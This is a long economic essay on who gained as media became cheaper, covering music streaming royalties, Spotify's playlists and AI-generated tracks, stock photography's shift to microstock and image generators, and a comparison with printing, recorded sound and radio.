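Songwriters complained mainly that recordings earned more than three times as much as songs. The majors own large publishing businesses as well as labels, and on the average terms above they keep about 74p of every pound paid for a recording but about 16p of every pound paid for a song. Songwriters argued that this gave the majors a reason to keep the song's share low. The CMA replied that the song's share had risen from 8% in 2008 to 15% in 2021, which would be unlikely if the majors had succeeded in holding it down. It accepted that a further increase might have to come out of the labels' share, and that the labels could easily resist it.

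Merck Mercuriadis, whose company Hipgnosis bought song rights as investments, criticised the CMA for not using its powers to fix the problems it had identified, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Record labels welcome UK competition authority report on streaming*. Performers had a separate complaint about old contracts, which matter because much of what people stream is old. Most of these contracts do not mention streaming, and the Council of Music Makers, a group representing musicians and songwriters, objected in *The Economics Of Music Streaming* (2023) that labels usually decided alone how to apply them to it.

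Kevin Brennan, a Labour MP on the committee, introduced a bill to strengthen musicians' rights. MPs debated it in December 2021, but the government preferred a voluntary industry agreement, and the bill went no further. Osborne showed that both sides used misleading figures. Songwriters' representatives said that Universal's chief executive, Lucian Grainge, would earn more in 2021 than all UK songwriters had earned from streaming and sales in 2019. Osborne estimated that British songwriters' worldwide copyright income was about £905 million in 2021, while Grainge received about £236 million. The labels' trade body, the BPI, argued that songwriters' real earnings had risen 11% since 2008 while labels' revenue had fallen 19%. These figures were correct but ended in 2019, and labels' revenue had since grown faster than songwriters'.

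### Spotify's profits and the audiobook bundle

Labels and publishers recovered years before the platforms made money. Spotify had its first full year of profit in 2024, after raising prices and cutting staff. In 2025 its revenue was about €17.2 billion and its operating profit was about €2.2 billion. It said it had paid the music industry more than $11 billion that year. Labels, publishers and distributors received most of this money first, and how much musicians got depended on their contracts.

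The terms of the song licence strongly affect what songwriters and publishers earn from streaming. In the United States, a modern version of the 1909 compulsory licence covers streaming, and the royalty is mainly a percentage of the service's music revenue. In March 2024, after adding 15 hours of audiobooks a month to its standard American plans, Spotify began to report those plans as bundles, which allowed it to count only part of their price as music revenue. Billboard estimated that songwriters and publishers would receive about $150 million less in the first year.

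The Mechanical Licensing Collective, which collects these royalties, sued Spotify. A federal judge dismissed the case in January 2025 but later let the collective file a revised claim. Universal and Warner negotiated direct licences with Spotify for their songs, reportedly on better terms. They could do this because Spotify also needed their recordings, which the compulsory licence does not cover. Smaller publishers had no recordings to withhold, so they had less bargaining power.

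### Playlists and the platform's own leverage

A service needs each major's catalogue, but it has some control over which tracks people hear. The CMA found that about 20% of UK plays in 2021 came from playlists the services made, and another 11% from autoplay and stations, where the service chooses the next track. Listeners' own playlists accounted for 42%, though listeners had first found many of those tracks through the services' recommendations.

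In *Platforms, Promotion, and Product Discovery* (2018), the economists Luis Aguiar and Joel Waldfogel compared songs' plays just before and just after Spotify added them to its biggest playlists or removed them. A place on Today's Top Hits, which had 18.5 million followers, raised a song's plays by almost 20 million and was worth between $116,000 and $163,000 in royalties. Songs that were already becoming popular are unlikely to explain the increase, because the comparison used the days on either side of each change. Songs that Spotify picked for its New Music Friday lists were also much more likely to succeed, including songs by new artists. The royalty pool hardly grows when Spotify promotes a song, so most of the extra income comes from other musicians.

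In Spotify's Discovery Mode, a label or artist can choose a track for extra promotion, and Spotify takes a commission on the plays that follow. Bhargava, Chen and colleagues argue in *The Canary in the Coal Mine* (2025) that new artists have to accept lower pay or be harder to find. The CMA thought the tool might help artists without a major label get noticed. Labels once paid disc jockeys for this kind of attention, a practice known as payola, and both Coase's defence of payola and the objections to it apply to Discovery Mode too.

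In *Mood Machine* (2025), the journalist Liz Pelly used internal messages and interviews with former employees to describe a more direct way for Spotify to save money. From about 2017, Spotify ran a programme called Perfect Fit Content, which favoured background music that production companies supplied on terms cheaper for Spotify. By 2023, more than 150 mood playlists, such as Deep Focus and Cocktail Jazz, consisted almost entirely of this music. Many of the tracks appeared under invented artist names. Some of the musicians had accepted upfront payment and given up ownership of the recordings, much like the session players of the 1940s. Spotify denied it had encouraged staff to add the tracks to playlists. When similar reports appeared in 2017, it said it had never created fake artists and paid royalties on every track.

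Nobody outside the company knows how much money the programme saved, but its logic resembles that of BMI, which gave broadcasters a substitute for ASCAP's songs. People who want quiet piano music while they work don't usually insist on a particular pianist, so a service can replace one recording on these playlists with a cheaper one. It can't do that with hits, which give the majors most of their bargaining power.

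### What listeners gained

If streaming and piracy had removed the incentive to make good music, listeners would eventually have lost more than they saved. Waldfogel's 2012 paper on the quality of music since Napster tested whether quality had fallen, using three measures. The first was the number of albums and songs from each year that critics later put on their lists of the best music. The other two were sales and radio play, adjusted for the way interest fades as music ages, on the reasoning that music people keep buying and playing for longer is probably better. None of the measures showed a fall in quality after 1999, and the two based on sales and radio play showed a rise.

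Labels' revenue was collapsing in those years, so the result suggests that cheaper recording and distribution made up for much of the lost income. Waldfogel's later estimate of the benefit from extra songs, described in the first section, also suggests this. Neither result shows that musicians were well paid. Bhargava and colleagues report that a 2023 census of UK musicians found an average music income of £20,700 a year, with 43% of respondents earning less than £14,000. In another survey, for a study commissioned by the UK Intellectual Property Office, streaming supplied only 6% of respondents' music income.

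### AI tracks and the royalty pool

Home recording made music cheaper to produce, but somebody still had to write and perform it. Tools such as Suno, with which a user can make a finished song from a written request, remove most of that work. They also change the arithmetic of the pool. If people play human recordings H times and AI recordings A times, the human ones receive

H ÷ (H + A)

of the recording money. If AI tracks took 10% of plays and subscription income stayed the same, every other recording would earn 10% less, even if no particular song had lost its audience to a machine.

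Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement point out that a million songs with one play each earn as much from the royalty pool as one song with a million plays, so an uploader can succeed by quantity alone. Some services have changed their rules to make this harder. Spotify, for example, now pays recording royalties only on tracks with at least 1,000 plays in a year, so those million songs would earn nothing there. The rule also stops payments to many human musicians with small audiences, and their share goes to more popular tracks.

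Deezer, a French streaming service that detects and labels AI music, received about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in January 2025. By October 2026, when it published *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, it was receiving close to 90,000 a day, and on some days they were the majority of new tracks. These tracks get only 1% to 3% of plays on Deezer, and up to 85% of those plays in 2025 were fraudulent. Fraudsters typically upload tracks and have software play them repeatedly to collect royalties. If 85% of the plays are still fraudulent, genuine plays of AI tracks make up less than half a percent of Deezer's total. Deezer leaves AI tracks out of its recommendations, so the share may be higher on services that recommend them.

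Real listeners sometimes choose AI-generated music. The Velvet Sundown, a band that appeared on Spotify in June 2025, had more than 850,000 monthly listeners before its creator said it was AI-generated. In a 2024 experiment by Friedrichsen and colleagues, listeners rated AI songs above human ones when they did not know which were which. When they knew, they were less willing to pay for the AI songs or to hear them again. Most of this effect came from pop listeners.

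The most widely quoted forecast of the damage comes from CISAC, the international confederation of societies that collect royalties for songwriters and other authors. CISAC commissioned the study from a consultancy, PMP Strategy, and uses the results to campaign for licensing rules, so it benefits from a large number. The forecast is that by 2028 AI music will take about 20% of streaming platforms' revenue, and that 24% of music creators' income, €4 billion a year, will be at risk. That 20% is almost seven times the top of Deezer's current range for AI music's share of plays. The forecast could still prove right if recommendation systems began to favour AI tracks or if listeners stopped caring how a song was made.

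Labels can ask AI music companies for payment, and some have signed deals with them. Streaming platforms lose if fraud and poor-quality tracks drive subscribers away, and Spotify said in September 2025 that it had removed more than 75 million spam tracks in a year. But a platform that made its own background music with AI could keep the royalties it now pays to others. Some majors have clauses that let them reopen their contracts if a service has too much of its own music. If platforms did this, those clauses would matter more than they did in 2022, when the CMA thought no service could credibly threaten to replace the majors' catalogues.

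## Stock photography, 2000 to 2026: agencies, amateurs and image generators

Many of the photographs in brochures, advertisements and company websites come from stock agencies, which license ready-made pictures from their catalogues. Like a record label and a streaming service combined, an agency takes in photographers' work, sets the price and controls what buyers see first in a search. Since 2000, costs in this trade have fallen, first because digital cameras and the web made pictures cheap to take and deliver, and later because image generators could produce them without a photographer.

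### The trade before 2000

In the 1990s photographers sent slides to an agency. Its editors chose some, copied them and printed a selection in catalogues that they mailed to designers and publishers. A buyer told the agency how they planned to use a picture, and the agency quoted a price based on the size, number of copies, countries and length of time. A picture typically cost a few hundred dollars, but using one in a national advertising campaign could cost thousands. The agency usually paid the photographer half.

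Film, models and travel were expensive, and most agencies took only professionals with a large body of work. Companies such as PhotoDisc were the first to break with pricing by use. They sold discs of royalty-free pictures, which a buyer paid for once and could use as often as they liked. Getty, an agency that started in London in 1995, merged with PhotoDisc in 1998.

### Pictures for a dollar

iStockphoto began in 2000 as a site where designers swapped pictures for nothing. Its founder, Bruce Livingstone, soon started to charge a small fee, and in 2006 a basic picture cost $1 to $5. Shutterstock, which the programmer Jon Oringer started in 2003 with his own photographs, sold monthly subscriptions. Contributors, as the sites called the people who uploaded pictures, needed only a digital camera and an internet connection, and many had other jobs. The trade called the new business microstock.

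In a 2006 *Wired* article, Jeff Howe described how iStockphoto affected one professional photographer, Mark Harmel. A museum in Washington planned to license several of Harmel's pictures at a discounted $100 to $150 each, then found similar ones on iStockphoto for about $1. Harmel earned about $69,000 from 100 stock photographs in 2000 and about $59,000 from more than 1,000 in 2005. His income per picture fell by over 90%, and his total fell less only because he had so many more pictures.

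A photographer's income from stock is the price times the photographer's share times the number of downloads. The table shows how many downloads it takes to earn $100 on four sets of terms. The first three are illustrations, and the last is an example from *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025), a study of a large present-day marketplace.

| Terms | Price | Photographer's share | Sales needed to earn $100 | Agency keeps on those sales |
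|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional licence | $200 | 50% | 1 | $100 |
| Microstock | $1 | 25% | 400 | $300 |
| Microstock, low share | $1 | 15% | 667 | $567 |
| $30 monthly plan for 10 pictures | $3 | 33% | about 101 | about $203 |

If 400 people download the $1 picture, the photographer earns as much as from one $200 licence, and the agency earns three times as much. Each buyer pays 99.5% less. Sales can rise this much because bloggers, teachers and small shops will buy at $1 but would never have paid $200. Most pictures do not sell 400 times, however. Of the 3.3 million pictures in Goldberg and Lam's sample, 73% had never sold.

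### How the agencies kept a larger share

In February 2006 Getty bought iStockphoto for $50 million. Getty's chief executive, Jonathan Klein, told Howe that if some business was going to take Getty's customers, Getty might as well own it. In 2021 Getty also bought Unsplash, a site that gives photographs away.

iStockphoto paid 20% to contributors who also sold elsewhere and up to 40% to those who sold only through iStockphoto. From 2011 it tied the rates to each year's sales, and the lowest rate fell to 15%. Shutterstock made a similar change in June 2020. Until then a contributor's pay per download had risen with lifetime earnings and never went back down. Under the new schedule every contributor starts each January at 15% and climbs towards 40% as downloads accumulate. Someone with 600 downloads in a year, at $1 each, would earn 15% on the first 100, 20% on the next 150, 25% on the next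 250 and 30% on the last 100. That comes to $137.50, or about 23%.

The change mattered most for subscriptions. Shutterstock's biggest monthly plan offered 750 pictures for about $200, or 27 cents each. A 15% share of that is 4 cents, so contributors got the minimum payment of 10 cents. The old schedule had paid at least 25 cents. Shutterstock had some reason to complain about the old terms, since it paid out almost the whole fee when a subscriber used the full allowance. But most of the cut fell on people with small sales.

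Contributors organised a boycott and some took their portfolios off the site. Shutterstock kept the schedule, and *Is AI Art Another Industrial Revolution in the Making?* (2023) still gave 15% to 40% as the usual royalty range for stock photography. The boycott failed because a contributor who removes 1,000 pictures from a catalogue of several hundred million takes away little that a buyer will miss, whereas Universal can damage Spotify by withdrawing its recordings. Contributors could upload the same pictures to other sites, but those sites paid similar rates.

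Buyers gained the most from microstock, and some amateurs earned money from pictures that agencies would previously have rejected. Professionals who sold ordinary subjects lost. Shutterstock's shareholders did well. The company listed on the stock market in 2012, and its founder, Jon Oringer, became a billionaire the next year. The agencies that won had both a large catalogue and a search page that small buyers already used. Corbis, which Bill Gates founded in 1989, had a large catalogue but opened its own microstock site only in 2007. It rarely made a profit and sold its pictures to a Chinese company in 2016.

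### A marketplace that let AI images in

Image generators such as Midjourney and DALL-E produce pictures from written descriptions. Contributors soon began uploading these pictures to stock sites, and Goldberg and Lam studied what happened on one unnamed site. It offers almost half a billion pictures and videos. It charges the same for every picture on a given plan, so an image generated in a minute costs the buyer as much as one that required hiring a model and flying to a location.

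In December 2022 this marketplace announced that it would accept AI images if contributors labelled them, and the policy took effect six months later. It did not allow AI in pictures of real brands or in news pictures. Goldberg and Lam treated each of 1,841 search terms as a separate market. The 395 terms that were brands, such as Starbucks and Chanel, could serve as a comparison group because the ban kept AI images out of them. A site-wide change should have affected both the brand terms and the rest.

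Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, gave newer estimates. The table shows both sets, as changes relative to the brand searches.

| | 2025 estimates | 2026 estimates |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +119% | +136% |
| Artists uploading | +89% | +47% |
| New images made without AI | −20% | −15% |
| Artists uploading images made without AI | −22% | −29% |
| Sales, all images | +48% | +82% |
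| Sales, images made without AI | −32% | −28% |

The 2025 paper's introduction gives smaller increases, 78% for images and 39% for sales. Waikar (2025) repeats them in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*. Both figures are differences in logarithms, which understate large percentage increases.

Sales of human-made pictures fell by about 30% in both versions, while total sales rose. The marketplace gained in both, because it keeps 67% of the net price whoever made the picture. Dividing the change in sales by the change in the number of artists gives a fall of 22% per artist in the 2025 version and a rise of 24% in the 2026 version. These figures are rough because Goldberg and Lam could see only whether a picture had ever sold, not how many times, so the effect on anyone's income could be quite different.

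The measured "exit" may include artists who stayed on the site. The count of artists working without AI covers those who uploaded at least one such picture in a given month, so someone who switched entirely to a generator would drop out of it while still selling there. New images made without AI had also already fallen by about 14% in the first six months after the announcement, before the policy took effect. Those artists were probably reacting to what they expected, or to the policy itself, more than to lost sales.

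The brand searches are an imperfect comparison because 82% of new pictures sold there, against 24% in other searches. Any photographers who moved into brand pictures to escape AI would also raise the comparison group's figures and make the losses elsewhere look too big. But the two groups had moved together before the policy, and other comparison groups gave broadly the same results.

Pictures of recognisable people legally need a signed release from the person shown, and this seems to have protected some photographers. In searches dominated by people, total output rose by about 145%, against 87% in other searches, but the number of artists working without AI fell slightly less, by about 20% against 24%. Goldberg and Lam suggest that human photographers can use releases to set their work apart. AI images were also more popular with sellers in the searches dominated by people, which may be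 because hiring models is expensive.

Buyers probably gained, but how much is less clear than it first seemed. In 2025 Goldberg and Lam found that AI images added variety to the site. In a 2026 summary, Goldberg reported that AI images cluster heavily around similar characteristics, which may limit their value to buyers, and that human artists have moved into niches.

### What other studies found

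Illustrators on Pixiv, a Japanese site for sharing drawings, reacted similarly. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, found that those who drew characters popular with AI users, such as Pokémon, cut their uploads more than others. They also avoided the tags found on AI images and drew a wider range of characters.

The opposite happened on a Chinese platform where customers commission art. According to *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (2023), prices fell after image generators appeared, but human creators received more orders and revenue. Established creators gained most, and newcomers using AI did not take their market share. Much of the new demand came from individuals with simple needs. A commissioned artist can use a generator to finish an order faster, whereas a stock photographer competes with every picture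 anyone else generates. The study is also from 2023, when generators were much weaker.

Some photographers leave a site because their pictures are used to train AI, before any AI image competes with them. In 2020 Unsplash released 25,000 pictures for training commercial AI systems. According to Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*, photographers whose pictures were included left the site at a higher rate and uploaded less than others, and professionals reacted more strongly than amateurs.

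### Selling the catalogue to AI developers

Agencies own hundreds of millions of pictures with written descriptions, which AI developers want. In 2022 Shutterstock announced a partnership with OpenAI, banned images from other companies' generators and set up a Contributor Fund to pay people whose pictures had been used to train the software. It earned $104 million from licensing to AI developers in 2023, about 12% of its revenue. Since 2022, news publishers, book publishers and record labels have also signed licences with AI developers.

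The fund pays contributors according to how many of their pictures are in the data Shutterstock licenses. Individual payments are small because the datasets are so big. Suppose an agency licensed 500 million pictures for $100 million and passed on 30%. Each picture would earn 6 cents, so a contributor with 1,000 pictures would get $60. Paying by quantity also has the same weakness as music's royalty pool. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) warns that without reliable detection of AI images, contributors might upload masses of them to claim a larger share of the money.

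Paying creators for training data may even speed up the replacement of their work. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) models a platform that sells both creators' work and its own AI-generated content, and earns less on the creators' work. The platform therefore sells as much AI content as it can without driving creators away. Creators who are also paid for training data will stay even if they sell less, so the platform can sell more AI content. This result depends on the platform controlling both prices, and it would be weaker where buyers could easily find the same photographers elsewhere.

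Shutterstock's licensing income has proved unreliable. Its revenue from data, distribution and services was $15.8 million in the third quarter of 2026, down 76% from a year earlier, according to secwatch.observer's *Shutterstock Q3 revenue falls 33% to $173.9M* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. That implies revenue of about $66 million a year earlier. The category covers more than AI licences, so they may not explain the whole fall. Such deals are few and large, so quarterly revenue is volatile, and a developer that already has a dataset may see little reason to pay for it again.

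### Getty v Stability AI

Getty sued Stability AI, a British company that had not paid it for pictures. Getty accused the company of copying millions of pictures from its websites to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. The High Court in London ruled in November 2025, and *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others* (Wilkins, 2025) summarises the case.

Getty had dropped its main copyright claim before the end of the trial because it could not prove that the training had happened in Britain. It kept a narrower claim that the finished model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith agreed that software could count as an article under the law, but held that the model was not a copy because it had never stored any of Getty's pictures. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly about piano rolls in 1908. Getty won only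 on trade marks, for a limited number of generated images that reproduced its watermarks.

If the ruling stands, a developer can train a model abroad without a licence and offer it in Britain, leaving agencies with much less bargaining power. In December 2025 the judge let Getty appeal on the copyright point but refused Stability permission to appeal on trade marks (Popple and Acton, 2026). Each side had by then spent more than £7 million (Hersey, 2025, *Getty granted appeal bid in UK AI images dispute but costs mount*). The appeal reached the Court of Appeal in November 2026 (previewed in Pinsent Masons, *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*). Even a win for Getty would not settle whether training inside Britain needs a licence, because Getty had abandoned that claim.

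### The failed merger and the agencies' position

In January 2025 Getty and Shutterstock agreed to merge in a deal worth $3.7 billion. American regulators cleared it, but Britain's Competition and Markets Authority was concerned about competition in news pictures and required the sale of Shutterstock's editorial business. Getty called off the merger at the start of July 2026 (Ray, 2026, *Getty Images Pulls Plug on $3.7 Billion Shutterstock Merger*; Dina, 2026, *Getty scraps $3.7bn Shutterstock merger over UK conditions*).

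The two companies had earlier offered to sell that business themselves, according to Law360's *Getty Abandons Shutterstock Buy Amid Spinoff Mandate*. Getty may have decided that it wanted the news pictures after all, but it is at least as likely that the rest of Shutterstock had become less attractive. Shutterstock's content revenue, which comes mainly from selling pictures and video, was 19% lower in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Subscribers fell from 1,060,000 to 890,000 and paid downloads from 111.7 million to 90.9 million. The company also wrote $203.3 million off the value of businesses it had bought.

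Content revenue per download was about $1.74 in both years, so Shutterstock was losing revenue because customers were leaving, not because it was cutting prices. Some may have moved to rival agencies or to design software that includes pictures, and the figures don't show how many now generate their own images instead. Goldberg and Lam thought buyers on the marketplace they studied were unlikely to do this, because they were paying mainly for a reputable source and clear rights. But their data end in 2024, and image generators have improved a great deal since.

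Microstock strengthened the agencies because it produced far more pictures than anyone could look through, so buyers needed the agencies' search pages to find the right one. A person who can describe a picture to an image generator no longer needs the search page or the catalogue, and the income from that person goes to whoever runs the generator. Agencies have built or licensed generators too, but there they compete with much larger AI developers, and most of their buyers can leave.

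They are safer in news and sport, where the buyer needs a photograph of something that happened. Image generators can't produce that, and photographers need accreditation to get close to many events. Getty is strong in this business, and it was the part of the market where the British regulator feared a merger would leave too little competition.

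## What the five cases have in common, and where they differ

Stock photography best fits the claim that intermediaries gain most when media become cheaper. Agencies kept a growing percentage of each sale while photographers earned far less per picture. Streaming fits the claim only in part, and early printing hardly at all. The table gives the answers to the four questions from the first section. Printing has two rows because the trade developed so differently in London and in the cities of continental Europe.

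| Case | What became cheap | Who controlled what stayed scarce | How prices and incomes moved | What law the winners obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printing in continental cities, 1450–1600 | Copying books | Almost nobody, once the skill of casting type had spread | Prices fell 2.4% a year; many printers fell into debt; leading professors' pay rose | None that kept new printers out |
| London book trade, 1557–1840 | Copying books | The Stationers' Company, then a small group of established firms | New books stayed expensive; median pay for a novel doubled after 1814 | The charter of 1557 and the copyright act of 1710 |
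| Recorded sound | Repeating a performance | Labels, through their catalogues and contracts | Thousands of theatre jobs disappeared; about 200 well-paid studio jobs appeared | The two-cent song licence of 1909; the 1947 ban on the union's fund |
| Radio | Reaching another listener | Licence holders and two network companies | Listeners paid nothing; songwriters' rate fell from 5% of revenue to about 2.5% | Free licences; no payment for recordings |
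| Streaming | Copying and delivering recordings | Three major labels | Subscriptions fell over 20% in real terms; new artists' royalty rates rose | A 1995 American right to payment for some digital plays |
| Stock photography | Taking, delivering and later generating pictures | Agencies with big catalogues and popular search pages | $1 pictures undercut $200 licences; photographers' share fell from 50% to 15–40% | None; Getty's copyright claim against Stability AI failed in 2025 and is under appeal |

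In every row except the first, a few firms owned most of what stayed scarce. Woodbridge and O'Hare (2026), in *Dream Machine*, expect AI to be different. They argue that once technical skill is cheap, only taste and intent will have commercial leverage. Something like this was true of Walter Scott and Jascha Heifetz, who could take their work to another firm. But good taste did not exempt photographers from Shutterstock's pay schedule, and it earned singers nothing when American radio stations played their records.

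Not every entry in the last column resulted from successful lobbying. Record companies had objected to the two-cent rate that later suited them, and publishers had not asked for the longer copyright term of 1814.

### Pay and percentages

The claim could mean that creators ended up with less money, or that intermediaries kept a larger percentage of the revenue. Creators can earn less while keeping a larger share if total revenue shrinks.

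| Creators | Their income | The intermediary's percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Authors and scholars, 1450–1600 | Little from book sales; leading professors' salaries rose | No figures |
| British novelists after 1814 | Median payment up 101%, or 59% without Scott | No earlier figure; half the profits in many contracts |
| Theatre musicians after 1926 | Total pay fell sharply | Not applicable, since they earned wages |
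| Songwriters on American radio, 1940–1942 | Down about 23%, by the broadcasters' estimates | Up slightly: stations kept about 97.5% of revenue, not 95% |
| British recording artists, 2001–2021 | Total probably fell, since industry revenue fell 40% | Down for labels, on new contracts; down for platforms since 2008 |
| Stock photographers, 2000–2020 | Income per picture down over 90% in one documented career | Up from 50% to between 60% and 85% |
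| Stock photographers facing AI images, 2022–2024 | Sales of human-made pictures down about 30% | Unchanged at 67% |

Only the songwriters and the microstock photographers lost on both measures, and the songwriters' loss may have been smaller than the table shows. In 1941 ASCAP's general manager, John Paine, estimated that ASCAP would receive about $4.2 million a year if all broadcasters accepted Mutual's terms. According to Time, that was about $550,000 less than ASCAP had taken in 1940, a drop of about 12%. NBC and CBS then settled for less than Mutual had paid, so the true loss was probably between 12% and the figure in the table.

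Recording artists in Britain are the clearest case of a group's share of revenue rising while its income fell. If they received 20% of recorded music revenue in 2001, which is a guess, and 26.3% in 2021, the average rate for major-label artists that year, their share rose by nearly a third while their combined income fell from £374 million to £293 million after inflation. More people were also dividing the money. The platforms' percentage appears to have fallen from 41% in 2008 to 32% in 2021, but the CMA's *Music and streaming market study final report* (2022) describes the 2008 split as only indicative because it comes from largely qualitative research.

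When AI images arrived, human photographers lost sales on the marketplace that Goldberg and Lam studied. The marketplace kept its take rate at 67%, so the take rate did not reflect their loss.

Theatre musicians were not paid a percentage, but their total pay fell by far more than any change in a royalty rate could explain. Leiter counted 4,085 musicians working in American theatres of every kind in 1950, who together earned $7.07 million. In 1929, theatres paid their musicians almost that much every seven weeks.

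### Which explanations fit

Buyers gained most where new intermediaries could easily enter. An extra printer in a fifteenth-century city cut prices there by 25%, and microstock sites charged about 99% less than traditional agencies. Prices stayed high in the London book trade, which a small group of firms controlled. Streaming fits this pattern less well, because the subscription price fell in real terms even though the major labels' share of British plays has stayed near 75% and only two independent labels have more than 1%. Free copying probably held the price down, because a service that charged too much would have sent people back to piracy.

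Easy entry helped creators less. Microstock sites competed for customers and had more pictures than they needed, so photographers who left Shutterstock found similar rates elsewhere. Creators gained when firms competed to sign them, as Decca and RCA Victor did with Heifetz and as labels now do with singers who have a large online following. This is consistent with Doctorow's argument, since he accepts that creators do well when many buyers want their work.

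Economists disagree about what competition did even in printing. Marginal Revolution's *Technological Change and the Market for Books, 1450-1550* (2025) reproduces the abstract of a paper by the Stanford economist Qiyi Charlotte Zhao, who argues that printers avoided direct competition by producing different books and trading them widely. They also made shorter, simpler books for poorer and less educated readers. In their LSE article, Dittmar and Seabold agree that price competition pushed printers to vary their products, but think high transport costs kept most competition local. If Zhao is right, readers gained more from variety and less from local price wars than the 25% figure implies. In both accounts, readers gained and no firm could close the trade to competitors.

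Creators' pay depended largely on whether the technology copied their work or replaced it. The same technology could do both. Sound film copied the work of about 200 studio musicians and replaced thousands of theatre musicians. Microstock copied amateurs' photographs, which then replaced professionals' pictures of the same subjects. Studios still needed their musicians, who could therefore organise, and film companies signed their first contract with the union in 1938, according to World Radio History's *International Musician*. By then, theatre musicians could not bargain by threatening to strike, because theatres no longer needed them.

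Synthesisers are a counterexample, because they could imitate string sections and other instruments without copying anyone's performance. The American musicians' union negotiated a ban on them in commercials in 1969. In 1982 its central London counterpart voted for an outright ban, after Barry Manilow had used synthesised strings. In *AI and the creative industries*, Davies, Siddique and colleagues (2025) report that music sales rose from under $5 billion to over $40 billion between 1970 and 2000, and that American employment in film and music grew. But they found no detailed study of what synthesisers did to musicians' jobs, and the employment figures combine music with cinema, so session violinists could have lost a lot of work without visibly changing the total. Netflix, which would benefit from cheaper production, funded the report.

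Musicians succeeded by withholding their work together in 1942, when record companies needed them for every new song. The same tactic failed for ASCAP in 1941 because BMI had other songs to offer, and for Shutterstock's contributors in 2020 because customers did not miss their pictures. A boycott's success therefore seems to depend mostly on how easily the buyer can find a substitute, so it is hard to treat boycotts as a separate explanation. It also depends on whether the buyers stay united, and in both disputes of the 1940s a smaller company broke with the others.

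The effect of law is easiest to see on American radio, where stations need both songwriters and singers but only songwriters have a right to payment. A right can still be worth little to the person who first holds it, as copyright was to authors who sold theirs to get published. Strengthening a right may also matter less when it is already strong. MacGarvie and Moser note that extending today's copyright term, which lasts until 70 years after the author's death, might not raise authors' pay at all.

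Shapiro offers a further explanation, that the winners in media are now the companies that control the moment when people choose what to watch or hear. The argument starts from the total enterprise value of a set of large media companies (what investors think the businesses are worth, debts included), which roughly doubled between 2018 and 2025. Nearly all the increase went to consumer platforms such as Meta, YouTube, TikTok, Netflix and Spotify. Cable and satellite companies lost value even though they also deliver programmes to people's homes, so delivery alone does not seem to be enough. Shapiro argues that a platform that also steers people's choices grows faster and can direct attention in ways that strengthen its position with suppliers.

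The theory fits stock photography well. Contributors uploaded hundreds of millions of pictures, and the agencies' search pages decided which ones a buyer saw. It also fits Spotify's playlists, but Spotify's income has not followed it closely. Streaming services kept a smaller share of revenue even as they gained influence over listening, and Spotify had no full year of profit until 2024. The major labels' catalogues were still harder to replace than Spotify's recommendations. In radio, the networks' influence over listeners came with scarce frequencies and long contracts, so it is hard to tell how much that influence would have been worth without them.

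Shapiro's comparison also leaves out creators and audiences, because it covers only large companies. Shapiro's *Media Mental Model* estimates that the creator economy, in which people make and sell media without a traditional publisher or studio, is worth about $300 billion and is growing much faster than corporate media. It names consumers as the clearest beneficiaries of cheaper media. In *The Year(s) Ahead in Media*, Shapiro argues that studios, labels and publishers are slowly losing bargaining power as creators learn to finance and market their own work, though the major labels have been surprisingly resilient.

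Most creators may not gain from this. Shapiro (2025), in *Infinite Content*, describes how online networks favour whatever is already popular, because users and creators both want to be on the biggest platform and audiences take popularity as a sign of quality. A few platforms and stars can therefore gain at the expense of the old intermediaries and ordinary creators. Koenig found something similar in American towns that got a television station, where top entertainers' earnings rose but the total number of entertainment jobs fell.

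These explanations probably account for where different parts of the money go. Competition among intermediaries seems to matter most for what buyers pay. Substitutes and legal rights matter most for what creators earn, and control of choice matters most when there is far more work than anyone could look through.

### Winners who lost the next round

Many winners did not keep their position for long. Fust probably won Gutenberg's workshop but soon faced competitors in other cities. Theatre musicians gained from silent film and then lost to sound film. Congress outlawed the union's recording fund three years after Columbia and RCA Victor agreed to pay into it. In 1940 NBC had two radio networks and an agency for performers, but by the end of 1943 it had sold one network and given up the agency. Traditional photo agencies lost business to microstock, and microstock agencies may now be losing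 it to image generators.

In pay television, bargaining power shifted in a similar way without any new way of making programmes. In the 1980s, by Shapiro's account, a cable company was the only supplier in its area and could dictate terms to the channels. A 1992 law, and then competition from satellite, gave the channels' owners more power. In the late 2000s cable companies grew more willing to let channels go off the air during disputes over fees, but they always gave in first.

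A few advantages have lasted much longer. The major labels kept their catalogues through the collapse in CD sales and then used them to get good terms from streaming services. American radio stations still pay performers nothing for broadcasting their recordings, a century after the first broadcasts. Owning popular works or having a favourable law seems to have protected businesses through changes in technology better than skill with a particular machine did. But legal protection can also end, as it did in 1774 when London's booksellers lost their claim to perpetual copyright.

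### Nordhaus's 2.2%

According to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), the Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in the American economy outside farming captured about 2.2% of the total surplus from innovation between 1948 and 2001. If that figure applied to media, it would seem to leave little for intermediaries.

Nordhaus uses the term Schumpeterian profits, after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, for what the firm earns from innovation above a normal return for investment and risk. These profits depend on how fast innovation raises productivity, what fraction of the gain the innovator keeps in the first year, and how fast that profit fades as rivals copy the idea or patents run out. In a steady state, as a share of sales, they are roughly

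first-year fraction × productivity growth ÷ rate of fading

With a first-year fraction of 50%, productivity growth of 2% a year and fading of 10% a year, this gives 10% of sales. NBER's summary gives 2% for the same numbers. But it also puts these profits at half the return on capital, which is 20% of sales in its example, so 10% must be the right figure.

Nordhaus's own estimates were much lower. He put the innovator's share at 7% in the first year, shrinking by 20% a year. Suppose an innovation is worth 100 a year to society for as long as people use it. The innovator collects 7 in the first year, 5.6 in the second and 4.5 in the third. After 15 years it has collected about 34 out of 1,500, a little over 2%. By then its extra profit is almost gone, while everyone else continues to benefit. This simple version ignores discounting, which would give the early profits more weight. In *Schumpeterian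 Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), Nordhaus added estimates for major industries and again concluded that consumers received most of the gains.

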